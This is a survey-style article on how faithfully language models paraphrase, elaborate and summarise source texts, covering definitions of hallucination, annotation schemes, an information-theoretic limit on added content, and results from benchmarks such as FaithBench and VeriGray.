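# Faithfulness of Language Model Paraphrase, Elaboration and Summarisation

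## What faithfulness to a text means and how errors are counted

In research on language models, a generated text is *faithful* if the text it was based on supports every claim in it. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text by predicting one word after another. People often ask them to work from an existing text, for example to make an email politer, explain a contract or cut a forty-page report to half a page. The text the user supplies is the *source*. Anything in the output that the source does not imply is *unsupported content*, whether or not it is true. Researchers usually call it *hallucination*.

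What the user may fairly expect depends on the task. Take this short passage, adapted from an example in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) by Ji, Lee and colleagues:

> The FDA, the American drug regulator, approved its first vaccine against Ebola in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. To produce the vaccine, scientists had to sequence the DNA of the virus, identify possible vaccines and run successful clinical trials.

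### Paraphrase, summary and elaboration

The relation that separates the tasks is *entailment*: one text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. Researchers often work with something looser. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, count a text as entailing another when a person who reads and trusts the first would infer that the second is most likely true. They also give a logical version, in which φ_T and φ_H stand for the meanings of the two texts and B for knowledge that all speakers of the language share:

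(φ_T ∧ B) ⊨ φ_H

"Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" entails "The Mona Lisa is Leonardo's work", provided B includes the rule that what a person paints is that person's work. The second statement does not entail the first, because a work need not be a painting. Researchers disagree about how much knowledge of the world belongs in B.

A paraphrase should entail the source and follow from it. One for the vaccine passage would be: "It took until 2019, five years after the outbreak of 2014, for a vaccine against Ebola to win approval from the FDA, the American drug regulator. Scientists could produce it only by sequencing the virus's DNA, identifying candidate vaccines and completing successful clinical trials." People ordinarily judge paraphrases more leniently than this. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) describes a corpus of sentence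 pairs in which only 64% of the pairs that annotators accepted as paraphrases entailed each other. In another 28%, entailment held in only one direction, and in 8% it held in neither. In one pair from the last group, annotators treated having a higher chance of getting something as equivalent to getting it, a difference that would matter in a medical leaflet.

A summary needs entailment in only one direction, from the passage to the summary. For example, "The FDA approved its first Ebola vaccine in 2019" follows from the passage but doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct it.

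An elaboration deliberately adds information that doesn't follow from the passage, such as that Ebola is a viral disease that often kills, or that a clinical trial tests a treatment on human volunteers. Srikanth and Li (2020), in *Elaborative Simplification*, define a sentence in a simplified article as an elaboration if its content is semantically missing from the original. They studied news articles that professional editors had rewritten for children. One original mentioned that some mummies still have arteries, and the editor added a sentence explaining that an artery is a tube that moves blood through the body. Wu, Sheffield and colleagues (2023), in *Elaborative Simplification as Implicit Questions Under Discussion*, treat such additions as answers to implicit questions raised by the text, here presumably "What is an artery?". Every elaboration of this kind is unfaithful by the strict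 definition, so a standard for elaboration has to specify which additions are acceptable.

Developers have sometimes applied the same standard of faithfulness to different rewriting tasks. In *RewriteLM*, Shu, Luo and colleagues (2023) trained a rewriting model at Google with an automatic score that was zero unless an entailment model gave at least 0.7 out of 1 in both directions, from source to output and from output to source. This rule applied to every kind of rewrite, but an elaboration also had to be at least twice as long as the source, and a shortened text at most 60% as long. Taken literally, these rules require an elaboration to double the length of the source without adding information, and a shortened text to cut at least 40% of the length without losing any. Human annotators wrote 102 elaborations for the same project, which averaged 378 words against 211 in the sources, yet scored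 0.92 for following from the source. Either the annotators mostly spelled out what the source already contained, or the entailment model failed to detect additions.

Faithfulness as defined here does not cover *omission*, meaning source content that the output leaves out although the reader needs it. Entailment tests cannot identify omissions in a summary, because a summary leaves things out by design and only the reader's needs determine which gaps matter. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) shows that a summary can mislead even when the document fully supports each sentence taken by itself. Its 1,600 summaries came from 16 systems that only select and copy sentences from the document. At least one annotator marked 149 of the summaries as misleading, and both annotators agreed on 79 of them. Some studies therefore score completeness separately from faithfulness.

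### Faithful and true

*Factuality* means that an output's claims are true of the world, whatever the source contains. The vaccine passage contains a mistake, because the Ebola virus carries its genes in RNA and has no DNA. This mistake lets us fill every cell of the following table.

| Relation to the passage | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The FDA approved its first Ebola vaccine in 2019. | Scientists sequenced the DNA of the Ebola virus. |
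| Contradicted | The Ebola virus has no DNA. | The FDA approved its first Ebola vaccine in 2021. |
| Neither | The vaccine comes from the drug company Merck. | The vaccine comes from the drug company Pfizer. |

Only the top row is faithful. A summary that repeats the error about DNA is faithful even though it is false, and correcting the error without saying so would make the summary true but unfaithful. Which one a user would prefer depends on the task. Someone checking the passage for errors before publication needs the summary to keep the mistake, while a student reading up on vaccines does not.

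Most work on summarisation judges a summary by whether its source supports it. *HALoGEN* (2025), a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), counts an unsupported statement in a summary as hallucinated even when it is correct. Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer (2025), in *Trust but Verify*, a survey of more than 40 studies, likewise describe unfaithful content as content without verifiable support in the source. Other branches of the field judge statements against facts about the world. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, illustrate the conflict with a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, is asked where he lives, and answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that answer a hallucination, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might not.

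Liu and colleagues propose that evaluators always state what they take to be true, how much of that the model can see, and which authority takes precedence in a conflict. For summaries, they make the source the only authority. However, their definition counts an output as hallucinated only if at least one claim is *false*, and it labels claims that cannot be settled *unknown*. Read literally, it could therefore leave out the sentence about Merck, which the strict definition counts as an error.

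### Contradictions and additions

The bottom two rows of the table correspond to an older division of hallucinations into two types. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gave this division its standard form for summaries. An *intrinsic* hallucination misuses material from the source, and an *extrinsic* one adds material from elsewhere. The paper's example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had just picked as their candidate for mayor of London, with Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is intrinsic because it wrongly combines details from the article. Another called the candidate Nigel Goldsmith, which is extrinsic because the name Nigel doesn't appear in the article. A third placed the election in 2016, which is correct but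 still extrinsic because the article doesn't give the date.

Ji and colleagues later defined the two types by their logical relation to the source instead of by where the content comes from. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, while the source neither supports nor contradicts extrinsic ones. The two sets of definitions mostly agree, but they classify some errors differently. For example, one system in the London study described Goldsmith as a "former London mayoral candidate". The error is intrinsic under Maynez and colleagues' definition because the words come from the article. It would be extrinsic under the later definition because the article does not rule out an earlier candidacy.

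True additions like the 2016 date were rare in that study. The researchers collected one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles from four systems, all far weaker than current models, and had three annotators mark each summary. For the best system, 26.9% of the summaries were faithful and another 7.8% were unfaithful but true. More than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. The researchers still argued for tolerating additions that are true and improve the summary, but noted that the field had no consensus on this.

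*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) has since changed the definitions again. It uses *extrinsic* for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and *intrinsic* for output that contradicts the input or lacks support in it. The sentence about Merck, which was extrinsic under the 2022 definitions, is intrinsic under these. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) applies "hallucination" to any factually incorrect, contradictory or fabricated content, whether or not there is a source. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition determines what a benchmark measures. Two rates for "intrinsic hallucination" may therefore have little in common. The older definitions are still more useful for paraphrase, elaboration and summary, because there is always a source to compare the output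 with.

### Where additions come from

Additions are possible because a model draws on more than the source. At each step it computes a probability for every word that could come next:

p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}; θ)

Here x is the source together with the user's instruction, y_1 to y_{t−1} are the words generated so far, and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training that carry whatever the model retains of its training texts. The model uses all of these to compute a single set of probabilities, which doesn't show whether the source or the parameters made a word likely. For example, "Merck" is probable after "The vaccine comes from the drug company" because many texts on the web put it there, but in the output it looks the same as a word copied from the source. Further training can make unsupported words rarer, but the output still won't show which words are unsupported.

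Training can also encourage additions. Maynez and colleagues point out that the summarisers of the time learned to give high probability to the words of a reference summary, which does not in itself reward faithfulness. The reference summaries in their study were the opening sentences of BBC articles, and 76.9% of them contained something that the rest of the article did not support. A system that imitated them well would therefore have learned to add unsupported material.

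*TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) asked five models to summarise interviews and council meetings, with each summary focused on one topic. When the topic barely came up in the transcript, information from outside the transcript became much more common in the summaries. The exception was GPT-3.5-Turbo, the strongest of the five, whose summaries tended to cover other parts of the discussion instead and occasionally stated that the topic was not discussed.

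### Sentences and summaries

Suppose a model summarises a report in five sentences that make fifteen claims, and the report does not support one of those claims. The error rate is about 7% if we count claims, 20% if we count sentences and 100% if we count summaries. Published hallucination rates differ in which of these units they use, so a rate is hard to interpret without its unit.

The step from sentences to summaries is simple arithmetic. If a share p of sentences is unsupported and errors occur independently of one another, a summary of n sentences contains at least one with probability

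1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 6% and n = 5, this gives 1 − 0.94^5, or about 27%. For ten sentences it is 46%, and for twenty it is 71%. Both starting values are realistic. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) annotated 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries, about five per summary, and found roughly 6% of the sentences by GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model that year, to be unfaithful. The same model can therefore have errors in 6% of its sentences and about a quarter of its summaries.

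The share of summaries containing an error would be 6% if every error fell in a summary that was wrong from beginning to end, and 30% if no two errors shared a summary. Assuming that errors are independent gives a figure close to the upper limit. Ding and colleagues tested whether an unfaithful sentence makes the next one more likely to be unfaithful. They found at most a weak link, though their confidence intervals do not rule out a modest one.

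Tang and colleagues supply a better check, because they report both rates for the same summaries. Theirs averaged 2.7 sentences. Putting that average into the formula gives these predictions for GPT-3.5-Turbo:

| Material and topic | Unsupported sentences | Summaries with an error, predicted | Summaries with an error, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council meetings, main topic | 4.4% | 11% | 10.9% |
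| Interviews, main topic | 8.8% | 22% | 22.2% |
| Council meetings, marginal topic | 9.4% | 23% | 19.8% |
| Interviews, marginal topic | 13.6% | 32% | 27.2% |

The formula's predictions are very close for main topics but too high for marginal ones, especially with a weak model. On marginal topics from council meetings, WizardLM-7B had errors in 42.4% of its sentences. The formula therefore predicts errors in 77% of its summaries, but annotators found them in 49%. Part of the gap may come from summaries that are shorter than average, but the likelier reason is that errors cluster in particular summaries. When the source contains almost nothing about a topic, errors can run through the whole summary, while the summary of the next topic has none.

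A sentence's risk of error also depends on its position. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that errors in long summaries tend to cluster towards the end. For the same average risk per sentence, this uneven distribution makes at least one error only slightly more likely, but a reader who spot-checks the opening sentences will be too confident in the summary.

All of this assumes the strict rule that one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. People who give a single verdict on a whole summary do not seem to apply this rule. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models rate every sentence in four collections of summaries, each summary already having one human verdict. They compared the human verdicts with each summary's lowest sentence rating, which corresponds to the strict rule, and with its average rating. The average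 matched the human verdicts better for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two. They also reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had judged faithful, and found that 61 were unfaithful. A rate of unfaithful summaries based on one human verdict per summary will therefore tend to be lower than the formula predicts, even when the sentence errors are counted correctly.

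## Where elaboration ends and new information begins

Anyone counting unsupported sentences first has to decide how to treat a sentence like "The vaccine comes from the drug company Merck". The passage about the Ebola vaccine does not imply it, but a reader can confirm it in a minute. Many useful elaborations also add facts that the source does not imply but that are easy to check.

### Logical classes

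Ding and colleagues designed their annotation scheme for such cases. It relates a single output sentence s to the source D and to a body of world knowledge E. The scheme divides the shared knowledge B from the earlier logical definition of entailment. Vocabulary, grammar and the conventions of conversation stay with D, because a reader needs them to understand it, and the rest of B goes into E.

| Class | Condition | Example |
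|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, and every event, relation and state in s has an equivalent in D | An article reports that investigators opened a jet's black box in Moscow on Friday. The summary repeats this in other words. |
| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, but something in s has no equivalent in D | Eugene got the 2021 athletics championships without a bidding contest, as Osaka did in 2007. The summary adds that this is not the first such case. |
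| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | José Aldo is about to defend his title for the eighth time, against Conor McGregor. The summary makes it McGregor's eighth defence. |
| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and D ∪ E ⊭ s | Golfers hit five holes-in-one on one day, which equalled a record. The summary credits the record to one player who hit two of them. |
| Out-Dependent | D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s | An article mentions the 46th year of the Booker Prize. The summary calls it the 2014 prize. |

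The remaining sentences are labelled *No-Fact* if they have no factual content (an offer to explain more, for example) or *Ambiguous* if their possible readings fall into different classes. One summary, for instance, described a factory moving "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007", where 2007 could be the year of the protests or of the move.

The scheme's main example of the Out-Dependent class comes from a golf article, which reports that Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963 and received his sixth in 1986. The summary says that Nicklaus won the Masters Tournament six times. The annotators found nothing in the article that connects the jacket with winning the tournament, so D ⊭ s. The missing premise is that the Augusta National golf club presents a green jacket to the winner of the Masters. Adding that premise from E makes it possible to infer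 six wins from six jackets, so D ∪ E ⊨ s. Annotators who chose this label had to cite a reliable web page for the missing premise so that others could check their decision. About 9% of the sentences in the corpus received this label.

The definitions narrow the dispute to whether a link is part of the language or a fact about the world, but they do not settle it. A golf journalist might argue that "green jacket" means a Masters win in the language of golf, much as "the crown" can mean the monarchy. The link would then be a matter of vocabulary, and the article alone would support the sentence.

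The conditions also ignore relevance. If E alone entails a sentence, then D and E together also entail it, so "Paris is the capital of France" would count as Out-Dependent in a summary about golf. The label shows where the evidence for a sentence lies, not whether the sentence belongs in the output.

Finally, Ding and colleagues assume that D and E do not contradict each other. The vaccine passage breaks this assumption because it wrongly says that the Ebola virus has DNA. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every sentence, so the definitions, read literally, would classify even the false claim about Pfizer as Out-Dependent. For sources that contain mistakes, the scheme needs an extra rule about which authority takes precedence, like the one that Liu and colleagues ask evaluators to state.

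### Questions that a text raises

The account by Wu and colleagues supplies the missing condition of relevance. It draws on a theory from linguistics called *Questions Under Discussion*, in which every sentence of a text answers a question, usually an unspoken one, that arises from what came before. An elaboration is then an explicit answer to a question that the original left to the reader. Producing one takes two steps. Given the preceding sentences C, the writer first settles on a question q and then writes an answer e, which a model would have to imitate by way of two probabilities:

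P(q | C), then P(e | C, q)

The elaborations used to study the questions came from Srikanth and Li, who had collected them from 1,042 news articles and their simplified versions. Software matched sentences between the two versions and found 6,207 simplified sentences without a counterpart. Crowdworkers read 4,178 of these and confirmed that 1,299 contained new content. Because the method detects only whole sentences, it misses short insertions such as "the American drug regulator".

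Wu and colleagues showed annotators each elaboration with the five sentences before it and the three after it. The annotators wrote a question that the elaboration answers and that a reader could plausibly ask from the context alone. In one article, two brothers from Honduras travel north until they reach the Rio Grande, and the editor added that the river divides the United States from Mexico. The annotator's question was why it mattered that they reached the river. The annotators also marked the phrase each elaboration explains. Almost half of these phrases include a verb, so editors explain events as well as terms.

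An automatic classifier sorted the 2,878 questions by type. The table lists the five most common types, each with an example from the paper. The last column shows what a writer would need to know to answer the example question.

| Type of question | Share | What the editor added | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 34% | People who work at call centres help others over the phone. | General |
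| Example | 16.2% | One of the two American parties is the Democrats. | General |
| Consequence | 13.9% | The tightrope walker Wallenda has no nets below in case of a fall. | Facts about Wallenda's walks |
| Cause | 12% | Some countries fear entering a war in Syria without knowing the facts. | Facts about those governments |
| Procedure | 8.1% | Satellites gave a drone directions to an aircraft carrier. | Facts about that flight |

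Concepts and examples make up half of the questions, and someone with a good general education could answer most of these without knowing anything about the news event. The other three types make up 34%, and their answers more often depend on facts about the particular case.

The type of a question is only a first guide, however. A better test is whether someone who knew the subject well, but had never heard of the particular case, could answer it. Why the brothers needed to reach the Rio Grande is a question about causes, but the answer is in an atlas. Another article is about a girl called Claudia who attends two schools each year. The editor added that switching schools makes learning harder, which is general knowledge applied to one child. A request for an example can also depend on the case, as when a report mentions that several clients have left a company and the reader wonders which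 ones.

Srikanth and Li's ratings show that an elaboration is seldom just a dictionary definition. Crowdworkers judged how closely each addition depended on its context. They rated 406 low, including a definition of "treaty", 423 medium, and 470 high, including the sentence about Claudia. Agreement between crowdworkers and experts was only moderate, but the spread is wide enough to show that a model could not elaborate well just by looking up difficult words.

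### A limit on what a model can add

The editor who wrote that there were no nets could have looked at a photograph or phoned the reporter. A model that has only the article can do neither, and we can use information theory to state the consequence exactly.

Let W be the state of the world, D the source together with the user's instruction, θ the model's parameters and S the output. The *conditional mutual information* I(X;Y|Z) measures how much, on average, learning Y reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. Suppose that the output depends on the world only through the source and the parameters. The model may also make random choices as it generates text, but those have no connection with the world. Then S reveals nothing more about W to someone who knows both D and θ:

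I(W; S | D, θ) = 0

The information that S and θ together carry about the world can be split up in two ways:

I(W; S, θ | D) = I(W; θ | D) + I(W; S | D, θ)

I(W; S, θ | D) = I(W; S | D) + I(W; θ | D, S)

The last term in the first line is zero, and the last term in the second line cannot be negative. It follows that

I(W; S | D) ≤ I(W; θ | D)

When a model elaborates on a source, the only information about the world it can add comes from its stored knowledge. It cannot create new information about the case the source describes. This is a form of the *data processing inequality*, the theorem that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its origin.

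The same argument holds for any single fact. Suppose an article describes an unknown acrobat's tightrope walk without mentioning nets, no training text covers the event, and nine out of ten such walks take place without nets. A model that adds "There are no nets" will be right nine times out of ten, but it would write the same sentence about a walk that had one. For a reader who knows how common nets are, the uncertainty about this walk is about 0.47 bits both before and after reading the sentence. A reader who didn't know can learn something about tightrope walking in general, though the sentence seems to report a fact about this particular walk.

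How much the limit matters depends on the source. Training texts contain a great deal about the Masters, so the right-hand side of the inequality is large and the limit hardly restricts a summary of a golf article. For a tenancy agreement, a patient's notes or an internal memo, the training texts usually contain nothing about the case, so any detail the model adds is at best a guess from general patterns. If the model can search the web, the pages it finds become part of its input, and D in the inequality includes them. Liu and colleagues similarly describe retrieval as changing what the model can see, but point out that the model may still misread what it finds.

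The inequality sets an upper limit, and a model can fall well below it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) defines a ratio that divides the information about the correct answer in the model's output by that in its internal state just before it answers. The ratio ranges from 0 to 1, and when it is close to 0, the model's internal state contains the answer but its output is still wrong.

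Elaboration can be useful even when it adds no information in the technical sense. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code, which carry a lot of information about an opponent's plans that nobody can use before decrypting them. If we measure only what a reader with limited time and computing power can extract, processing can create *usable* information, and the data processing inequality no longer holds. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same distinction for transformed data, which contain nothing new but can be easier to learn from. Similarly, a plain-English explanation of a contract gives usable information to a tenant who cannot follow the original. Many implicitly supported sentences also help in this way by spelling out a conclusion that the reader might not have drawn.

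The limit also does not determine whether an addition is true. Mutual information measures how closely two things vary together. If a model always named the wrong one of two companies, a reader who knew this would get as much information from its answers as from those of a model that always named the right one. A model can also answer a question when it lacks the stored knowledge to do so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that in a May 2025 test, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts at the same question, although the prompt asked it to answer only if it knew the answer.

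Readers cannot tell from the wording alone where an addition came from or whether it is true. In *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) took correct news summaries and added a short description to a name, using either the right entry from the database Wikidata or an unrelated one. One version of a summary places a hospital in Belfast, "a city of the United Kingdom", and another places it in Belfast, "a city in America". The article supports neither description, so only a reader who already knows where Belfast is can tell which is true. Language models asked to classify the summaries had the most trouble with the true additions.

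### Three positions on world knowledge

Researchers disagree about which additions to accept, and two test sentences illustrate the differences. One is the claim that Nicklaus won the Masters six times. The other comes from *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024). In a short conversation, Greg tells Betsy that he has to work late, and each tries to get the other to collect Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary called Johnny "their son".

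Nobody in the conversation says how Johnny is related to them. Ferracane and colleagues call such additions *circumstantial inferences* and explain them with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that cooperative speakers leave out what they both already know. Two parents would have no reason to tell each other that Johnny is their son, so the missing statement is not evidence against the inference. But Johnny could still be a nephew or a foster child, and general knowledge about families cannot rule this out. Ding and colleagues' definitions would therefore make the phrase Fabricated, which is a harsh label given that the guess is sensible.

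Another of the paper's examples shows how unreliable such guesses are. Cameron calls Peyton "Honey", and the summary describes Peyton as the daughter. Greg also calls Betsy "honey", but there the summary treats the two as a couple. The conversation between Cameron and Peyton would also fit a couple.

**The strict position** counts anything the source does not imply as a hallucination, so both test sentences are errors. The HALoGEN benchmark follows this rule for summaries. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) write in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* that most earlier researchers considered hallucination undesirable and tried to reduce all of it. Some users explicitly ask for the strict rule. The summaries in Ding and colleagues' corpus came from models prompted to rely solely on the passage, so even a true addition about the Masters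 broke that instruction.

The best argument for strictness is that a user can check the output using only the source, without having to work out which additions are true. Cao and colleagues' own data show why that matters. They examined 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries by BART, a model from before the current generation. Of the items that came from outside the article, 441 were true and 421 were false or impossible to confirm online, so a reader who accepted every addition would have been right about half the time. Current models know much more, but for private documents the limit above applies to them as well. However, strictness also rules out additions that few readers would object to. In Ferracane and colleagues' annotation, for example, "Joe Biden" is marked as an inconsistency because the speaker said only "Biden".

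Under the **world-knowledge position**, an addition is acceptable if it is true. Cao and colleagues defend this with an example in which an article about a speech on asylum seekers mentions only "Mr Juncker", and the summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. A reader who doesn't know the name needs that addition to understand why the speech matters. Maynez and colleagues agree, noting that writers of engaging sports reports draw on their understanding of the game. On this view the sentence about the Masters is acceptable, but "their son" is not, at least under Cao and colleagues' definition, because no reference work could confirm it.

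Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) go further in *FaithBench*, a benchmark of difficult summaries. They label a hallucination *benign* if world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supports it and a reader would find it acceptable or welcome. They label cases on which people may disagree *questionable*, and clear errors *unwanted*. "Their son" could well count as benign, since common sense supports it and most readers would not object.

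The choice of rule greatly affects the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had unwanted hallucinations in 49% of its summaries, which put it fourth among ten models. If questionable and benign additions also count, the figure is 84% and the model drops to joint seventh. These rates apply only to summaries on which automatic checkers disagreed, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use, but the change in rank would matter to anyone choosing a model.

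Ding and colleagues object that a label based on what readers welcome is too vague to apply consistently, and they found labelling mistakes that support the objection. One involves the summary in the table above that credits a single golfer with equalling the record for holes-in-one. The summary misreports the article, but of its four *FaithBench* annotators, one labelled it benign and two labelled it questionable. The Out-Dependent label still covers information supported from outside the source, but it requires a citation instead of the reader's approval.

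Under **the audience position**, the limit depends on who is reading and for what purpose. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) formalises this idea. A statement s is attributable to a source P if a "generic hearer" would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree to the sentence "According to P, s". This definition allows for some inference. For example, if a source gives George Harrison's date of birth and the month his first solo album came out, a hearer can agree that, according to the source, Harrison was 25 at the time.

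The level of confidence the test requires can depend on the stakes. "According to the conversation, Johnny is their son" may be good enough for a family catching up on messages, but a court deciding on custody should reject it. Ferracane and colleagues make a similar comparison with medicine, where inferring diabetes from a conversation about blood sugar has more serious consequences than inferring family ties. The usefulness of elaboration also depends on the audience. Srikanth and Li observe that an explanation after every sentence might help children but be unnecessary for adults who know the subject.

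The test's weak point is its reliance on a generic hearer. "According to the article, Nicklaus won the Masters six times" sounds right to a golf fan and unfounded to many other people, so Ding and colleagues reject the idealisation. Rashkin and colleagues concede that culture and expertise influence real annotators. In their example, a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. Whether it supports a total of 558 minutes for *The Lord of the Rings* depends on knowing that these three films make up the trilogy. In practice, they told their annotators to assume nothing beyond the text, which brings the procedure close to the strict position.

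Other studies encountered the same differences between readers. In a trial run for *FaithBench*, annotators struggled with summaries that required knowledge of European sports terms, and the researchers removed such passages. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that took "Red Devils" and "United" in a football article to be the same club, Manchester United. An annotator who didn't know the nickname could reasonably call the claim unsupported.

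Among 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks, Seo and colleagues found 159 whose correct label was debatable. For a fifth of these, or about 2% of all the claims, the main cause was knowledge that some readers have and others lack. The true share is probably higher, because people inspected only claims where at least one language model's verdict differed from the original label. Missing context and unclear wording caused more of the disputes than differences in knowledge did.

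For summaries and paraphrases, the strict rule is the safest default when nobody knows who will read the output. Counting Out-Dependent sentences separately lets a lawyer treat them as errors and an editor of children's news accept them. For elaborations, Ding and colleagues' classes and Wu and colleagues' questions work best together. An addition should follow from the source combined with knowledge someone can cite, and it should answer a question the text raises for its intended reader. The Masters sentence meets both conditions for a reader new to golf. A remark about Paris in the same article would meet only the first, and "their son" meets only the second. Stating the outside premise makes such additions easier to judge, as in "six green jackets, which go to winners of the Masters".

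## What human readers find when they check summaries sentence by sentence

The most direct way to measure faithfulness is to give people a source and a summary and ask them to mark whatever the source does not support. How researchers choose the texts, define support and handle disagreements between annotators can affect the measured rate of unsupported content as much as the choice of model does.

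Checking one sentence at a time guards against the leniency annotators show when they judge a whole summary at once. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these annotators rely on a general impression because checking everything takes so much effort. In one of their four collections, all five language models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had passed.

### One-sentence news summaries

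Later studies followed the approach Maynez and colleagues used in 2020 to check one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, written by four early systems and by BBC journalists. The annotators trained in two trial rounds. Three of them then read every summary beside its article and highlighted the words the article didn't support. They were strictly told to ignore how good the summary was in other ways.

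Each system included unsupported content in 73% to 79% of its summaries, about the same as the journalists' 77%. The journalists added outside material in 73% of their sentences, slightly more often than the systems did, but they misused material from the article in only 7%, compared with 17% to 20% for the systems. The researchers fact-checked only the systems' additions and presumed the journalists' were correct.

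These rates are conservative, because a summary counted as unfaithful only if all three annotators had highlighted the same word. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) brings together six datasets in which people marked unsupported words. One is a 2021 adaptation of the same four systems' summaries, in which 91% of summaries contain a marked word, compared with an average of 77% under the unanimity rule. The summaries are nearly the same, so the difference probably comes from how each team combined its annotators' marks.

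The type of summary also raised the error rates. *FEQA* (2020) compares systems trained on BBC opening sentences with systems trained on news summaries that mostly copy from the article. The second group was much more faithful, while two of the systems trained on BBC sentences made errors in more than half of the sentences they wrote. Error rates around 75% therefore come from early systems on an unusually demanding task.

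### Ten models on disputed passages

By 2024, blatant errors were easy to find automatically, so Bao and colleagues designed *FaithBench* to collect the difficult ones. They started from a public leaderboard run by the company Vectara, which held summaries by dozens of models. They chose ten models from eight families, mostly the smallest version of the latest generation, because small models are the most widely used. They kept a passage only if five automatic checkers disagreed with one another on at least seven of its ten summaries.

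Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked each suspect stretch of text as unwanted, questionable or benign and explained why. At least two annotators, and usually three, read each summary. The summary's overall label was the worst one given to any part of it. The table shows the share of summaries with a hallucination, counting first only those labelled unwanted and then those with any of the three labels.

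| Model | Unwanted | Unwanted or questionable | Any label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44% | 54% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 56% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52% | 59% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 70% | 80% |
| Phi-3-mini | 64% | 74% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 69% | 79% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70% | 75% | 84% |
| Command-R | 74% | 84% | 93% |

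The unrounded percentages are all multiples of 1/61, so each model's rate seems to be based on 61 summaries. If so, GPT-4o's lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo is only three summaries, which is too few to rank one above the other. GPT-4o had 24 bad summaries and Command-R had 45, a gap large enough to suggest a real difference.

These percentages don't estimate how often the models err in ordinary use. Some of the leaderboard's passages are meant to induce errors, for example by combining information about two unrelated people in the same profession. The requirement that checkers disagree then removed passages whose summaries were mostly undisputed, either because they were clean or because every checker caught their errors. Removing passages with obvious errors could make the rates too low for a model that makes crude mistakes, but for most models the selection must have raised the rates considerably.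 The passages are also short, with half of them between 106 and 380 words, so the results are weak evidence about long documents.

According to Huang and Lane's figures, annotators marked an average of 15% of the words in summaries from the *FaithBench* dataset and 3% in those from RAGTruth. Huang and Lane think differences in the annotation guidelines and in the models that wrote the summaries probably contribute to this variation.

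### Sentence labels for newer models

Ding and colleagues built their corpus, VeriGray, on the *FaithBench* passages. They dropped passages that contradicted themselves or were less than twice as long as their summary. For the remaining passages, they kept the existing summaries, discarded the old labels, and added new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and the small model Qwen3-8B. This gave 412 summaries with 2,044 sentences.

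Two graduate students who had published research on trustworthy AI did the annotation after passing a quiz on difficult cases. Their software highlighted the parts of the passage most relevant to each sentence, since finding the evidence takes the most time. One student labelled the sentence and the other reviewed the label. Five language models then labelled the sentences that the students had not marked as ambiguous or dependent on outside knowledge, and the students rechecked every label that differed from at least one model's. This procedure catches many errors, but those that both students and all five models miss stay in the data.

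Overall, the passage supported 74% of the sentences, and 61% did little more than reword it. About 15% were unfaithful, and most of these added something unsupported rather than contradicting the passage. Another 9% could be confirmed only with outside knowledge, and fewer than 1% were ambiguous.

The share of unfaithful sentences varied widely between models. It was 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 6% for GPT-5 and 32% for Qwen3-8B. If all thirteen models contributed about equally, each has roughly 160 sentences in the corpus, and the gap between Claude and GPT-5 is about five sentences, which is too small to show that Claude is more faithful. Qwen3-8B is clearly worse than both.

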